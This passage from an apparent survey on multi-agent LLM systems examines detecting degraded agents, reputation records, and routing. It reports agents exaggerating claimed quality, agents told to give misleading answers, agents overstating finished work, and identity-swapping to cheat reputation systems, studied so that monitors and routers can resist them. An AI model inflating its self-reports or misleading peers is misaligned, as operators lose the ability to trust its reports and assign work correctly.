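| SAC (three teams and a majority answer) | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS (reputation among peers) | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |

MeshHeal's lower token use is a more dependable result than its higher accuracy. It led Symphony, the best competing system, by 7.2 points on the knowledge benchmark but by only about one point on each of the other two. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two other pairs of models, MeshHeal led by 4.0 points with one pair and trailed by 0.4 with the other. In all of these tests, it used 44% to 56% as many tokens as Symphony.

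A separate run of 630 mathematics tasks measured how quickly MeshHeal reacted. One agent degraded first, then a second, and the researchers later restored both:

| Average over five runs (range) | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from degradation to isolation | 8.0 (2–16) | 12.4 (6–22) |
| Tasks from repair to normal work | 46 (30–63) | 45 (42–51) |

Recovery took about four times as long as detection, or longer, at least partly because an isolated agent gets a probe at most once every ten tasks. Over the 504 tasks after the first degradation, MeshHeal was only slightly more accurate than Symphony (81.2% versus 80.6%).

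Chen and colleagues also counted false isolations in a comparison using two pairs of models. With each pair, MeshHeal isolated both degraded agents and none of the four healthy ones. When CUSUM, the running score described in the previous section, used each agent's own review scores, it isolated two healthy agents with one pair and missed a degraded agent with the other. MeshHeal's result is encouraging, but with only eight healthy agents tested, its true rate of false isolation could be as high as 31%.

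MeshHeal reacts to degradation and does not forecast it. The degradation in these tests was sudden and extreme because the researchers imposed it by swapping the model. In an audit of the reviews, outputs from healthy agents scored 0.89 on average, and those from degraded agents scored 0.08.

A realistic decline would be much harder to detect. Suppose the shop's researcher went from failing 5% of searches to 15%, and reviewers gave every correct answer 0.89 and every wrong one 0.08. Its average score would fall by only 0.08, for a *z* of about 0.8, too low even for watched status. Reviewers would probably give many of its wrong notes high scores, since the note about Vortex Labs looked fine to anyone who didn't check the catalogue.

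Comparing agents with their neighbours would also miss a provider fault that degraded every agent at once, because all their scores would fall together.

### Reputations built on easy tasks

An operator can test every agent in a fixed team, but a buyer in an open market, where many companies offer agents, may have to rely on an agent's reputation. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as the standard a buyer sets for a given task. An agent with a good reputation would get more freedom and less monitoring, while one with a poor reputation might face spending limits and compulsory oversight.

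They discuss three ways to record reputation:

- a tamper-proof ledger of every completed task
- signed certificates from other parties, each for a specific skill
- scores for how an agent works, such as how clearly it explains its reasoning

The ledger has an obvious weakness, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge: an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Suppose two agents offer to do the shop's searches:

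| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of searches that are by brand | 5% | 50% |
| Failure rate on searches by product name | 2% | 2% |
| Failure rate on searches by brand | 30% | 12% |
| Overall failure rate on the ledger | 3.4% | 7.0% |

Agent A has a better record than Agent B, even though B is just as good at easy searches and much better at hard ones. A tamper-proof ledger doesn't correct this misleading comparison, because the entries are already accurate.

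Keeping a separate record for each type of task solves most of this problem. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes this and also gives more weight to stronger checks. In its invented example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success but only ten security audits, which were checked by automated scanners. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and human experts confirmed 85% of the audits as successful. The framework ranks the second agent higher for security work. That choice is sensible, but splitting the records leaves less evidence in each. With only 30 audits, the second agent's true success rate could be from about 68% to 94%.

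Reputation also depends on an agent keeping its identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines markets in which an agent's owner can abandon a damaged identity and create a new one. In such a market, an owner can profit from cheating when the immediate gain exceeds the value of the old reputation. The shop's own agents don't raise this problem, but they raise a related one when a provider puts a new model behind an old name, because the new model inherits the old model's record.

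### Choosing agents by their own claims

A new agent has no record, so a buyer may simply ask how good it is. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated what happens when some agents exaggerate. The simulation had ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three weak ones added 0.35 to 0.45 to theirs, which put their claims above everyone else's. Each method then assigned 100 tasks:

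| How the router chose an agent | Average quality of the work |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 |
| Highest claimed quality | 0.55 |
| Highest true quality | 0.95 |

Choosing agents by their claims did worse than ignoring the claims because every task went to an agent that exaggerated. This follows almost directly from the design, in which weak agents made the highest claims and the router did not discount them. Prakash also tried 36 combinations of pool size, share of dishonest agents and degree of exaggeration. The "paradox" of choosing by claims doing worse than choosing at random appeared in only ten of them, mostly when at least 30% of the agents were dishonest and exaggerated a lot.

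A test with real models adds little evidence. Prakash gave ten reasoning tasks to three versions of Claude, and the weakest version had the highest claimed quality. Choosing agents by claimed quality scored 8.90 out of 10, and choosing at random scored 9.30. But always choosing Claude Sonnet, which was both the best model and the judge, also scored 9.30, so the test couldn't show any benefit from knowing the agents' true quality.

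Prakash recommends labelling each quality score to show whether it came from the agent itself, observed performance, or an outside evaluator. These labels matter whether or not agents exaggerate deliberately. The file-review tests showed that agents overstate their finished work even when they aren't competing for tasks.

### Learning from peers or from verified answers

A system can instead learn each agent's quality from its work, using either other agents' opinions or known correct answers.

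RAPS uses opinions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, give every agent a "watchdog", a language model that judges each message from a peer as acceptable or not. The agent turns these verdicts into an estimate of how often the peer misbehaves:

estimated rate = (bad verdicts + 1) ÷ (all verdicts + 2)

A peer with two bad verdicts out of ten has an estimated failure rate of 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. Newer verdicts count for more than older ones. An agent can also ask others about a peer, but it gives their reports less weight than its own experience. It compares each report with its current estimate, and a report that differs too much counts against the agent that sent it.

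Li and colleagues tested RAPS by telling some agents to give misleading answers to knowledge questions:

| Agents in the team | With reputation | Without reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| Three honest, two misleading | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| Two honest, three misleading | 83.0% | 33.3% |

RAPS remained accurate even when most of the team was misleading, but in the MeshHeal comparison its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.3% when only two of six agents degraded. One possible reason is that the degraded agents in that comparison also used the weak model to judge their peers, so their judgments became unreliable as well as their work. The two results are hard to compare directly because Chen and colleagues used different models and tasks and were testing a rival to their own system.

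DEALS uses correct answers. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, first give the agents practice tasks with known solutions and record each agent's success rate on each type of task. An agent then passes a task to a neighbour if

difference in queue length + *V* × difference in success rate > 1

*V* sets how much quality matters compared with waiting time. This is the same rule as at the start of this section, with a longer queue counted against moving the task. With *V* at 80, a neighbour that succeeds 70% of the time gains 16 points over an agent that succeeds 50% of the time, so it gets the task unless its queue is at least 15 tasks longer.

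Taking the success rates into account made a large difference in a team of three unequal models. When the agents considered only queue length, they solved 44% of 140 mathematics problems. With *V* at 80, they solved 74%, and the strongest agent gave about 99% of the final answers.

Verified answers are better evidence than opinions because a wrong answer doesn't count in an agent's favor, however convincing it is. But DEALS needs an oracle for its practice tasks, and it freezes the success rates before the test begins. If the strongest agent got worse the next day, it would still receive nearly all the mathematics tasks. RAPS keeps learning but has no oracle. An operator could combine the two approaches by updating success rates from a regular audit sample, though neither study tested this.

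### Idle agents and silent failures

Every system that assigns work by past results also affects which results it collects next. Suppose agents A and B each fail 5% of tasks, and each gets a trial of 20 tasks. By chance, A fails three and B fails none, so the router sends everything to B. A's recorded failure rate stays at 15% because it gets no more tasks. If B's rate later rises to 10%, the router will still send tasks to B, although A is now the better agent.

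*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) builds this limit into a simulated labour market, where an agent's reputation changes only after paid work or a benchmark test. Giving newer verdicts more weight, as RAPS does, doesn't solve the problem either, because old verdicts lose weight only when a new one arrives.

One remedy is to try idle agents occasionally. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, describes a router that does this when choosing a language model for each request. It scores each model as

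estimated quality + bonus for uncertainty − penalty for cost

The bonus grows while a model is idle, up to about 14 times its normal size, so the router eventually tries the model again. MeshHeal's probes serve the same purpose.

Such trials can be expensive. If the shop sent 20 searches a day to an agent that failed 15% of the time instead of 5%, the two extra mistakes a day would cost it $400, at $200 each. Because a search changes nothing, the operator can avoid these losses by having both agents do the work and sending the customer only the trusted agent's answer. This doesn't work for a refund, because both agents would issue it.

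Trials don't help if the agent's failures are silent. In the earlier example of misleading records, agent A fails 5% of tasks and 90% of its failures surface, while agent B fails 10% and only 20% surface. Suppose the two share 2,000 tasks equally until a router moves everything to the agent with fewer recorded failures:

| | Equal shares | All tasks to B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that surface | 65 | 40 |
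| Real failures | 150 | 200 |

The move looks like a success because visible failures fall by more than a third, but real failures rise by a third. More trials would not correct the error, because their records would have the same bias. The same can happen when a model judges the work. In Taberner-Miller's tests, the router learned from a language model's scores, and such a router will favour an agent whose mistakes the judge tends to miss. Auditing a sample of each agent's work would correct the bias.

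### Deployments that act on a forecast

A limited search of research papers found no deployment that moves tasks between agents because of a forecast. Some may do this without publishing it, and the search didn't cover company blogs or news reports.

Liu's Predictive Reliability Framework, the closest published example, uses its forecasts to warn operators. Even if its health score did predict failed tasks, an operator would also need to know how the alternative agent would perform over the same eight hours before reassigning a task.

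A forecast also has to be better than waiting for an alarm. In the CUSUM example, where only a fifth of failures came to light, the alarm sounded about 380 searches after the researcher's failure rate rose from 5% to 15%. Suppose a correct forecast arrives just before the rise, and the operator immediately moves the searches to an agent that fails 5%:

1. The move avoids about 38 extra failures before the alarm would have sounded, which saves $7,600.
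2. Moving those 380 searches costs $1,900, so the net saving is $5,700.
3. If the forecast is wrong and the operator moves a full day's 1,000 searches, the shop loses $5,000.

With these figures, about 47% of the warnings must be right for the operator to break even. The 25% threshold at the start of this section was lower because it came from comparing moving the searches with never moving them.

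The faster the shop detects a decline, the less money a correct forecast can save. If the alarm sounded after 100 searches instead of 380, a correct forecast would save only $1,500, and about 77% of the warnings would have to be right. The shop may therefore gain more from checking extra searches than from predicting when the researcher will get worse.
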